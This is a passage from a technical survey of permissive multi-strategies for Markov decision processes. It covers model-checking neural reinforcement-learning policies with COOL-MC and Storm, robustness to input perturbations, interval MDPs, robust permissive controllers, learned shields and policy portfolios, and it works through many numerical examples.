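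## 2022 to 2026: checking many learned neural policies at once

The methods described so far decide which actions to allow. Reinforcement learning instead often produces a neural network that takes a description of the state and returns one action. A network that meets the specification may still fail if a sensor misreads the fuel level, or if an engineer retrains it from a different random starting point. To study such changes, researchers collect every action that one or more networks might choose in each state and check the resulting multi-strategy.

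This set may well be unsound, because the networks determine which actions it allows and the worst-case calculation only shows the worst result those actions can produce. Dräger and colleagues' program instead blocks actions until the specification holds.

### Letting one input vary

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a program of the same name that connects reinforcement learning to Storm. To check a single network, the program starts in the initial state, queries the network for an action, adds the states this action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. One test model is a taxi that has to complete two jobs without running out of fuel. The full MDP has 8,576 states, but the trained network reaches only 252 of them. Storm confirmed that the network always completes both jobs.

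To get a permissive strategy, the engineer picks an input, such as the fuel level, and groups the values that the controller might confuse. The strategy then allows every action that the network would choose for any value in the same group, with the other inputs unchanged. Suppose levels 8, 9 and 10 form a group, and at some location the network chooses north at levels 8 and 9 but west at 10. The strategy allows both north and west there at all three levels. Only the fuel reading is in doubt, so the taxi burns fuel as before. Storm computes the best and worst results over all the policies that the strategy allows.

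Gross and colleagues did this for two taxi networks to see what would happen without an exact fuel sensor. The gap between the best and worst results narrowed as the group got smaller.

The worst result can be too pessimistic if the sensor always makes the same error. In the MDP with the limit of 0.3, suppose the controller is a network that also receives a battery reading. If the reading is low, it plays a and then d, and if the reading is high, it plays b and then c. Either way the risk is 0.24. Grouping the two readings allows all four actions, so the results range from 0.16 to 0.36. But the controller can play a and then c only if the reading changes between the two decisions, which cannot happen if the sensor makes the same error throughout the run.

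*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) calls errors of the second kind, which have to stay the same, "sticky". In its example, the most harmful way to misread a sand texture at one point in the plan helps at another, so a sticky error does less damage overall than one that can change.

If the worst result over the set is unacceptable, the engineer can feed the network one fixed value for each group, such as 8 whenever the level is between 8 and 10. This gives a single policy from the set, and COOL-MC can check that policy separately.

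### Errors that an attack does not find

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) applies the construction to deliberate tampering. An attacker may change one input by at most ε in every state, so with ε = 1 a fuel level of 8 can appear as 7, 8 or 9. The permissive strategy contains every action the network would choose for any of these values. The network counts as robust if no such attack changes the probability of a given event by more than a chosen amount α.

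The table compares the worst possible error with an attack that uses the network's gradients to decide whether to raise or lower the same input.

| Input changed | Event | Increase in probability, worst error | Increase, gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| taxi's "done" signal, by 1 | taxi drives around forever with a passenger | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| taxi's fuel level, by up to 2 | taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | 1.00 | 0.25 |
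| position of an obstacle, by 1 | collision within 100 steps | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| non-renewable power output, by 1 | blackout within 100 steps | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| selling price of a stock, by 1 | bankruptcy | 0.81 | 0.08 |

The stock-trading network is likely to go bankrupt under a different error of the same size as the gradient attack's, but an engineer who tested it only with that attack would conclude that it was fairly robust. The worst-case calculation covers every error within the limit, including random ones and ones that change from step to step, and took at most 65 seconds in each case. *COOL-MC* (2026), a case study of blood-platelet stocks, suggests a similar check for small counting errors in the inventory.

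Each row covers errors in only one input, and robustness to errors in one input implies little about the others. Gross and colleagues trained the taxi network for another 5,000 episodes under attacks on the "done" signal. After that, those attacks had no effect, but attacks on any other input changed the probability by 1.

The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of inputs checked together. If each of ten inputs can be off by one in either direction, there are 3^10 = 59,049 combinations to try in every state. Other methods bound the network's output over a whole region of inputs, which also works for continuous inputs. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), these bounds can be too coarse to prove or refute a property, and refining them can take exponentially many steps.

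### Networks that behave alike until the task changes

A network can perform perfectly for reasons that may not carry over to a new situation. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy that achieved the highest possible survival probability in a model built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy relied mainly on the doses already given and much less on how the patient's condition was changing.

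Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, study networks that behave identically but differ internally. In classification, the Rashomon effect means that several models make the same predictions but rely on different features. Identical behaviour is harder to establish for policies, because a single policy may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so Gross, Betten and Spieker compare the complete Markov chains that the policies produce.

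They used the taxi again, this time with five jobs. Storm computed an optimal policy, and they trained 100 networks to imitate it, each from a different random starting point. COOL-MC built the Markov chain for every network. The chains for 82 networks were identical, and in these the taxi always completed all five jobs. The other 18 networks fell into nine groups, all of which failed the requirement, and some never completed five jobs.

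To look for internal differences between the networks, the paper ranks each network's inputs by how strongly a small change in them affects the output. The rankings often differ, though only slightly. In all 21 rankings listed, the "done" signal comes first, the fuel level and the taxi's two coordinates fill the next three places in varying order, and the passenger signal is fifth.

They then took five of the 82 networks, all with different rankings, and raised the number of jobs. At six jobs, the probability of completing them all ranged from 0.5 to 1. At seven, two of the networks never succeeded, one always did, and the other two succeeded with probabilities of 0.176 and 0.94.

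Identical chains show only that the networks agree in the states they visit during five jobs. A sixth job takes the taxi into situations that never occurred in training, where nothing makes the networks agree. This explains the divergence more simply than the networks' internal differences, which Gross and colleagues give as the cause. Their experiment has no comparison group of networks with the same ranking, so it doesn't show that the rankings predict which networks will diverge.

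Networks written by language models can diverge in the same way. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write a network's weights directly. All six networks written for two transport jobs were optimal, but only four always completed three jobs.

### Pooling the networks

Gross and colleagues combined the five taxi networks both by majority vote, which gives a single policy, and into a permissive strategy that allows every action chosen by at least one network. They report only the best result that the permissive strategy allows. The last column of the table follows from the individual results. Each network complies with the permissive strategy, so the strategy's worst case can be no better than the worst network's result.

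| Jobs | Single networks | Majority vote | Pooled set, best case | Pooled set, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 1 | at most 0.5 |
| 7 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 to 0.23 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With five jobs, the pooled set is sound but leaves no real choice, because the networks behave identically in every state the taxi reaches. With seven or more jobs, the set meets no useful requirement, because some policies it allows never finish.

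Even so, the set contains a policy that always completes ten jobs, which none of the networks can do alone. The pooled set is therefore useful as a shortlist, because Storm can search its smaller model and return a policy that succeeds. That model has 6,209 states and 12,149 transitions, compared with 72,064 and 335,544 for the full MDP. A policy that succeeds with probability 1 cannot be improved on. If the highest probability within the set had been 0.9, the smaller model could not have shown whether some action outside the set would do better.

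The guarantee then applies only to the policy that Storm returns. To certify the whole set, an engineer needs the worst case, even if every network in the set is safe, because a controller that switches between networks can mix their actions. If one network plays a and then d, and another plays b and then c, the controller can play a and then c, as with the flickering battery reading.

Checking each network separately is enough if the controller picks one network at the start of a run and keeps it. The pooled check is needed when the controller may switch networks during a run. If the pooled set is sound, the majority vote and every other rule that always picks one of the networks' actions also meet the specification.

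Pooling doesn't certify the next network trained on the same data, because that network may choose an action that no network in the pool chose. The 18 failures out of 100 suggest that a new network would fail with a probability of roughly 11% to 27%, at 95% confidence.

Varying an input covers errors in what one network receives, while pooling covers switches between the specific networks pooled. A sound result from either construction holds only for the transition probabilities in the model.

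Both also require Storm to hold in memory every state that the allowed actions can reach. In a collision-avoidance model on a 10 × 10 grid, the full MDP has about 1.1 million states and 119 million transitions, too many for Storm on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Storm could check the chain for a single network, which has a million states but only 29 million transitions. On a 12 × 12 grid, Storm could not check even a single network. A permissive strategy can have as many transitions as the full MDP, so Storm may run out of memory checking one even when it can check a single network.

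### Rule lists written by language models

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks each action a language-model agent proposes, such as issuing a refund, against formally written rules before the action runs. The proof guarantees that no forbidden action gets through, whatever the model proposes, but it doesn't bound how likely the permitted actions are to lead to a bad outcome.

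*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) gives a probabilistic guarantee for a set of policies. A language model writes an ordered list of rules for a whole family of environments, such as grids of different sizes and layouts. A rule might allow every move that brings a robot closer to its goal with no chance that the robot slips into the path of a moving obstacle. In each state, the first rule that allows at least one move determines which moves are allowed. The list is therefore a multi-strategy, and the model checker PRISM computes its worst case on a particular grid.

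On the grids, the robot has to visit three goals in order and avoid the obstacle, which gives several requirements with thresholds of 0.7 or 0.8. PRISM can check each requirement separately. If the worst case for each one meets its threshold, every compliant policy meets all the requirements. Separate checks would not work when searching for a single policy, because a policy that meets one requirement may break another.

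If a list fails, the language model receives the worst-case values and the states where runs most often go wrong. In one case, the probability of avoiding the obstacle before reaching the first goal was 0.187 instead of the required 0.7. The language model then changed a rule to exclude moves that could slip into the obstacle's path.

The system then fixes an order of preference, so that the list allows only one action in each state. PRISM checks this version before every run. The test results are for these single policies, so they don't show how often a list that allows more than one action in some states would pass.

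| Controller | Passed on new random grids | Passed on new grids with a set type of layout |
|---|---|---|
| Rule lists by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 60% |

Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds. Computing a new policy for each grid took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a list. Writing a new list took a median of 808 seconds, so the method saves time only if the system reuses the list.

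In a Pac-Man model where the probability of being caught had to be at most 0.56, no list passed for games longer than 20 steps. For games of 100 steps, PRISM could not build the full model, but here too, restricting the actions made it small enough to check, at 14.1 million states.

The guarantee applies to one grid at a time and assumes that the model of that grid is exact. In these models, a move slips to each side with probability 0.15. If the true probability were higher, a list that had passed the check could still break the limit.

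## 2022 to 2026: permissive sets when the model or the preferences are uncertain

A sound multi-strategy guarantees the specification only if the model's transition probabilities are exact. Engineers usually estimate these probabilities from data or take them from forecasts, and the figures can differ between sources. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* that different weather centres often give different chances of rain for the same region and time.

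In the MDP with the limit of 0.3, moderate errors in the probabilities remove all choice. Suppose the true probabilities of moving towards the bad state may each be up to ε higher than the model's values, which are 0.6 for a and c and 0.4 for b and d. The table gives the highest probability of reaching the bad state.

| Largest error ε | a, b and d allowed, or b, c and d | Only b and d allowed |
|---|---|---|
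| 0 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.3025 |

The multi-strategies with three actions stay safe for errors up to about 0.057. With an error of 0.1, only the policy b, d is still safe, and with an error of 0.15, no policy is.

Errors of this size are common when data is scarce. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) computes an interval for every transition probability so that, with 95% confidence, all the intervals contain the true values. Suppose a model has 1,000 transitions and each gets an equal share of the permitted 5% chance of error. If an outcome never occurred in 100 trials of an action, its probability may still be as high as 10%. Lowering this bound to 1% takes about 1,050 trials.

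They also tested shields built from observed frequencies as if those were exact. With small and moderate amounts of data, these shields often missed the required level of safety, although their agents earned high rewards. Shields based on the intervals met the requirement in every test, but with very little data the intervals were sometimes too wide to build a shield. Each measurement used only 15 runs for each of three random seeds, so the tests could have missed small violations.

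### One policy for many models, or many policies for one model

A robust MDP has a set of possible transition probabilities instead of one exact value for each transition. Research on robust MDPs normally looks for a single policy whose worst result over this set is as good as possible. A permissive strategy covers many policies, but under one fixed model. An engineer who wants alternatives and has an imprecise model needs a set of policies that all meet the specification under all the possible probabilities.

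The simplest robust MDPs are interval MDPs, in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound. Suilen, Badings and colleagues note in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) that the worst case for a single action is easy to compute. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes, and the table shows the probability of success from each.

| Outcome | Chance of success from there | Interval for its probability | Worst admissible probability |
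|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| middling | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| bad | 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.2 |

The calculation first gives every outcome its lowest probability, for a total of 0.75. It then assigns the remaining 0.25, starting with the worst outcome. The bad outcome gets 0.15, which brings it to its upper bound, and the middling one gets the other 0.1. The worst-case chance of success is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65.

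This calculation treats each action in each state separately, as if the errors were unrelated. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) note in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best robust policy is NP-hard for general sets of probabilities, and that assuming some such independence is the usual way to make it tractable. The assumption makes the results more cautious. If a robot's wheels slip equally often on every tile, an interval MDP still allows for the worst slip rate on one tile and a different one on the next. Parameter lifting makes the same simplification, and in both cases the guarantee also covers probabilities that drift during a run.

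### Intervals for preferences

Permissive strategies were first combined with intervals to handle uncertain preferences. Chen, Boggess and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, consider MDPs with known probabilities and several objectives, such as short routes and low risk. A person's preferences are weights on the objectives that add up to 1, and the best policy minimises the weighted sum. The weights are hard to determine exactly, because people give different answers to different questionnaires and may change their minds. Chen and colleagues therefore give each weight an interval.

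In their example, a rescue robot has to reach a victim and should avoid fires. Each attempt to move along a road succeeds with probability 0.9. The weight for distance lies between 0.2 and 0.7 and the weight for risk between 0.5 and 0.9, and since they add up to 1, the distance weight can only be between 0.2 and 0.5. Two routes are optimal for some weights in this range:

- a shorter one with an expected distance of 6.66 and an expected risk of 1.12;
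- a longer one with an expected distance of 8.89 and no risk.

The shorter route is better if distance has a weight above about one third. The multi-strategy contains both routes, so the robot can switch if fire blocks one of them before it reaches the point where they divide.

The method first computes the best policy for each extreme combination of weights and records the lowest and highest value of every objective. Here distance ranges from 6.66 to 8.89 and risk from 0 to 1.12. It then solves a MILP to find the multi-strategy that blocks the fewest actions while keeping every compliant policy within all these ranges. The MILP resembles that of Dräger and colleagues but tracks both the lowest and the highest total for each objective.

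Staying within the ranges is a weaker guarantee than matching the person's preferences. A route with a distance of 8.89 and a risk of 1.12 would be within the ranges, although both other routes are better for every weight in the range.

With three objectives, the first step can also make the ranges too narrow. Suppose three policies have totals of (0, 10, 0), (10, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 1). The third weight is fixed at 1/3, and the other two can each be anything from 0 to 2/3. The first two policies are best at the two extremes, and both have a third total of 0, so the computed range for that total contains only 0. With equal weights the last policy is best, scoring 3.67 against 3.33 for the others, but its third total of 1 is outside the range. The multi-strategy then has to exclude a policy that is optimal for preferences the person may well have.

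The table gives results for narrow intervals, where each weight could vary by 0.1 or 0.2, and for wide intervals, where it could vary by 0.9.

| Model | States | States with a choice, narrow | Time | States with a choice, wide | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone surveillance | 113,901 | 1 | 15.3 s | 5,996 | 43.8 s |
| Task scheduling | 57,086 | 7,939 | 132.5 s | 23,605 | 14.6 s |
| Team forming, two agents | 1,847 | 146 | 1.9 s | 189 | 2.3 s |
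| Team forming, three agents | 12,475 | none found | over 1 hour | none found | over 1 hour |

Less certain preferences leave more choices open because the ranges are wider. Model size is again a poor predictor of solving time. The solver failed on a team-forming model with one ninth as many states as the drone model.

Chen and colleagues also asked 100 people recruited online about routes on three maps. They obtained each person's weights in four ways, such as direct input and pairwise comparison, and used the spread of the answers as the intervals. Participants preferred a route based on their own weights to an arbitrary one 63% of the time. When participants compared a single route with a multi-strategy, they rated the multi-strategy more informative in 71% of answers and more satisfying in 56%, but overall preference was almost evenly split.

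The satisfaction result is fragile. Its p-value of 0.038 comes from a test that treats all 300 answers as independent, although each person gave three, and the result would not remain significant after a standard correction for the three comparisons. People may value seeing the alternatives without wanting to choose between them.

### Requiring safety for every policy and every model

Parker and Feng, who had also worked on the preferences research, later used intervals for the transition probabilities instead. Huynh and colleagues define a robust permissive controller as a multi-strategy for an interval MDP that meets the specification for every compliant policy and every admissible choice of probabilities. It must also be maximal, meaning that no larger multi-strategy meets this condition.

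Checking a given multi-strategy against this definition is hardly more difficult than before. The guarantee must hold for the worst allowed action as well as the worst probabilities. Both lower the value, so a single worst-case calculation covers them. In ordinary robust planning, by contrast, the controller chooses actions to raise the value while the worst-case probabilities lower it.

In their example, a robot in state s0 can use a fast or a medium action to reach a goal. The fast action reaches the goal directly with probability 0.78 and otherwise fails. The medium action is safer, but the robot has to use it twice in a row. Every probability may be off by up to ε. The table shows which actions the robot may use in s0.

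| Required probability of success | Largest error ε | Allowed in s0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.1 | fast |
| 0.60 | 0.1 | fast and medium |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | fast and medium |

With an error of 0.1, the fast action still succeeds with probability 0.68. The medium action loses more because the error can affect both of its moves. Suppose each medium move succeeds with probability 0.9, which fits the results in the table. Both moves then succeed with probability 0.81 in the exact model, which is higher than for the fast action. This falls to 0.85² ≈ 0.72 with an error of 0.05, and to 0.8² = 0.64 with an error of 0.1, just below the requirement. Once the error exceeds about 0.04, the fast action has the better worst case, which reverses the ranking from the exact model.

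### Two ways to write the program

Huynh and colleagues find the multi-strategy with a MILP that maximises the number of allowed state-action pairs. As in earlier programs, x is a lower bound on the probability of success from each state. The new difficulty is that this bound must hold for all of the infinitely many probability distributions admissible for an allowed action.

The average over next states is linear in the probabilities, so its lowest value occurs at a corner of the set of admissible distributions. The first encoding therefore needs only one constraint for each corner. The fast action has two outcomes, so its set is a line segment with two ends. With an error of 0.1, the constraints are x ≤ 0.68 and x ≤ 0.88 if the action is allowed, and the usual large constant switches both off if it is blocked.

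The number of corners grows quickly with the number of outcomes. Suppose an action has an even number of outcomes and every probability can be off by the same amount in either direction. At each corner, half the probabilities are at their upper bounds and half are at their lower bounds, which gives 6 corners for four outcomes, 252 for ten and 184,756 for twenty.

The second encoding replaces the list of corners with a short proof of the worst case, which comes from linear-programming duality. The solver picks a reference value λ for each action and compares the value of every outcome with it. If an outcome is better than λ, the excess counts with the outcome's lowest probability. If it is worse, the shortfall counts with its highest probability. The result is

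λ + Σ (lowest probability × excess) − Σ (highest probability × shortfall).

This value never exceeds the worst-case value, because each difference from λ is weighted by its most pessimistic probability. With the best choice of λ, the two are equal. In the earlier example with three outcomes, λ = 0.5 gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.65, which matches the direct calculation. The encoding needs two extra variables and one constraint for each outcome, plus a few for each action, so its size grows in proportion to the number of outcomes.

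The published version also has a variable and four constraints for each state-action pair, which set λ to zero in the main constraint if the action is blocked. These seem unnecessary because the large constant already switches off that constraint.

Neither encoding has an equivalent of the ranks that Dräger and colleagues used to rule out false values in loops. The correctness proof instead assumes that a preparatory step has removed every loop in which the controller could stay forever without reaching the goal. Intervals can create new loops of this kind. If a robot's attempt to leave a room succeeds with a probability between 0 and 0.2, the robot stays there forever in the worst admissible model. Suilen and colleagues avoid this problem by defining interval MDPs so that every possible transition has a lower bound above zero.

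### How much choice remained, and at what cost

Huynh and colleagues tested twelve models from four areas. In states with more than one action, the multi-strategies kept between 67% and 99.98% of the actions. A single policy always keeps one action per state, so the percentage it keeps depends only on how many actions the model offers. In these models it was between 23.7% and 50%.

The next table gives the largest model from each area. The numbers of choice states and blocked actions are calculated from the published percentages and variable counts.

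| Model | States | States with a choice | Actions in these states | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 640 | 352 | 1,344 | 9 |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 567 | 488 | 1,464 | 37 |
| Navigation around obstacles | 113,036 | 28 | 116 | 30 |
| Warehouse navigation | 11,012 | 4,006 | 8,012 | 2 |

The solver had to block only a few actions in three of the four models, but about a quarter of the actions in the obstacle model.

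The two encodings found equally permissive solutions but differed greatly in size and speed.

| Model | Constraints, corners | Constraints, duality | Time, corners | Time, duality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2,814,507 | 60,163 | 145 s | 4 s |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 2,858 | 22,071 | 2,565 s | 4,030 s |
| Navigation around obstacles | 226,724 | 1,132,840 | 3 s | 15 s |
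| Warehouse navigation | 26,049 | 146,261 | 0.7 s | 3 s |

Duality helps with the aircraft model, where actions have many possible outcomes. In the other three models, most actions have only one or two outcomes, so there are few corners to list, and duality's extra variables slow the solver down. An engineer could mix the encodings, listing the corners for actions with few outcomes and using duality for the rest.

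Huynh and colleagues present the method as scaling to hundreds of thousands of states, but solving time depends more on the number of choices, as it did with the earlier program for exact models. The solver took three seconds on the obstacle model, which has over 113,000 states but only 28 choices. It took between 43 and 67 minutes on the vehicle model, which has 567 states, 488 of which offer a choice. Computing a single robust policy for the vehicle took 0.04 seconds. The method could be far too slow for a model with 100,000 real choices.

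The definition covers only deterministic memoryless policies, but as in exact models, the guarantee also holds for policies that randomise or use memory. The search does not include multi-strategies that use memory or limit how often the controller may use an action, so it would still have to choose between a and c in the MDP with the limit of 0.3.

Every allowed action also counts equally, which has the weaknesses already described for counts of blocked actions. Uncertain probabilities add another weakness. In an example from Abate and colleagues, one action moves the process to a rewarding state with an unknown probability ξ between 0 and 0.5, and another does so with probability 2ξ. In the worst case ξ is zero and neither action earns anything, so a worst-case requirement does not distinguish them. A count weights them equally, although the second is better whenever ξ is above zero.

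Abate and colleagues use this example to argue for a tie-breaking rule for single policies. Among policies with the same worst-case performance, their method rejects any policy if another does at least as well under all admissible probabilities and better under some. A similar rule could remove inferior actions from a permissive set. Whether to remove them depends on what the set is for, since an inferior action may still be a useful fallback if the better one fails.

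### Permissive sets for systems with unknown dynamics

Huynh and colleagues start from given intervals, whereas Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, obtain them from data about a system with continuous states, such as a satellite whose power level and rotation can take any value in a range. They fit a statistical model that predicts the next state, and they bound its error. They then divide the state space into cells, which become the states of an interval MDP. The intervals cover the prediction error, random disturbances and the differences between points in the same cell. A guarantee for the interval MDP therefore carries over to the real system under any policy that treats all points in a cell alike.

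Their algorithm finds a permissive set by pruning instead of solving a MILP:

1. It allows every action in every state.
2. It computes the worst-case probability of a violation step by step, over all allowed actions and admissible probabilities.
3. As soon as an action's value reaches the limit, it removes the action and starts the calculation again. If a state has no other action left, it keeps the one with the lowest value.
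4. It stops when the values settle and no more actions have to go.

Starting states whose final value is below the limit are safe under every remaining policy. In the MDP with the limit of 0.3, the algorithm removes c, keeps d because s1 needs an action, and ends with a, b and d. This set is one of the two maximal multi-strategies, and Huynh and colleagues' program could return either.

Reed and Lahijanian state that the algorithm returns the maximal set of safe policies and never removes an action that could be safe. The set does not always contain every safe policy, since b, c is safe but missing in the example. In some models, the set is not even maximal in the weaker sense that nothing more can be added, because the algorithm may remove actions too early.

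Suppose the limit is 0.3 and some state y offers two actions. The first leads to a violation immediately with probability 0.4, and the second leads to one with probability 0.9, but only after a further step. The algorithm removes the first action while the value of the second is still zero. When the second action's value rises above the limit, it is the only action left, so the algorithm keeps it. Any earlier action that leads to y with probability 0.5 now appears to have a risk of 0.45 and is removed, although its risk would be only 0.2 if y had kept the better action. The resulting set is still safe but smaller than necessary.

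Building the interval MDP for a two-dimensional test system took about 16 minutes, and pruning then took under a second. Reed and Lahijanian then simulated the system from a million random starting points for 1,000 steps each and saw no violations, although the permitted violation probability was 0.05.

The satellite test shows how uncertainty limits such guarantees. The model had 51,450 states and 35 actions, and took 17 hours to build. The specification was to remain safe for the next two one-minute steps. The algorithm could guarantee this in 59.6% of the states, while in 20.4% no action was certain to meet it. In simulation, 1,000 satellites taking random allowed actions all survived ten orbits, and without the shield all failed. But the algorithm found no safe action when the specification was to remain safe forever.

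Reed and Lahijanian suspect that their six variables leave out too much, such as the direction the satellite's wheels spin. Long time horizons also magnify the remaining uncertainty. If the data can only show that the risk of failure is at most 1 in 10,000 per minute, the worst-case risk exceeds 5% after 513 minutes. Over unlimited time, the worst case is certain failure, even if the true risk is zero.

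Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues extend the risk budgets described earlier instead of using fixed action sets. They require the average budget over the next states to stay within the current budget for every admissible distribution. In the MDP with the limit of 0.3 and errors of up to 0.05, choosing action a leads to s1 with probability at most 0.65, so the agent can give s1 a budget of 0.3/0.65 ≈ 0.46. In s1, action d has a risk of up to 0.45 and action c a risk of up to 0.65, so the agent can play c on about 6% of its visits. With exact probabilities, it could play c on half of them.

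Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows is safe for all the models in the intervals. If the computed risks are exact, the best policy the shield allows also earns as much reward as the best safe policy. As the data grows, the intervals shrink and the best reward under the shield approaches that of an agent that knows the true probabilities. A multi-strategy has no such guarantee, because conflicts like the one between a and c remain even in an exact model. However, a multi-strategy is only a list of actions, so it is easier to read and to give to a human operator.

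### Portfolios of policies

A set of policies can also help a controller adapt to the true model. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) compute a small number of policies in advance, each suited to a different part of the range of possible models. At run time, a selector tries them and settles on the one that works best.

They measure a portfolio by its regret. For each possible model, they compare the best policy in the portfolio with the best policy for that model, and the regret is the largest gap between the two. In their example, a motor has an unknown slip level p between 0 and 1. The controller chooses a calibration c from 0, 1/8, 2/8, ..., 1 and succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)².

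| Calibrations in the portfolio | Largest regret |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1/2, 1 | 1/16 |
| 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 | 1/64 |

The experiments show a similar pattern. In a model of data-centre cooling, where the total reward can reach 2,080, the estimated regret fell from 14.3 with one policy to 3.9 with two and 0.8 with ten. These figures come from 1,000 sampled models at a time, so the true regret may be higher. Larger portfolios also take longer to search. With ten policies, the selector had found the best one in only about half of the tests after 10,000 trial runs, although by then its choice was nearly as good.

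Certifying a portfolio's regret is much harder than checking a multi-strategy. A multi-strategy only has to meet the specification under the worst policy and the worst model, which one calculation can find. Certifying a portfolio requires searching for the worst model while comparing the best policy in the portfolio with the best policy overall. Engelen and colleagues prove that this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities holds for all real values, even if the errors in different states are independent and the model has no loops.

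A portfolio with low regret needs only one good policy for each model, and the others may perform very badly, so it is not a permissive strategy. If the motor's slip level is 1, the calibration 0 never succeeds, but the selector has to try it to determine this. This is acceptable if failed trials have minor consequences. Otherwise, an engineer could choose the portfolio from a robust permissive set. Every trial would then meet the specification, and the selector could change policies during a run. The regret might be higher, though, because the set may exclude the best policy for some models.
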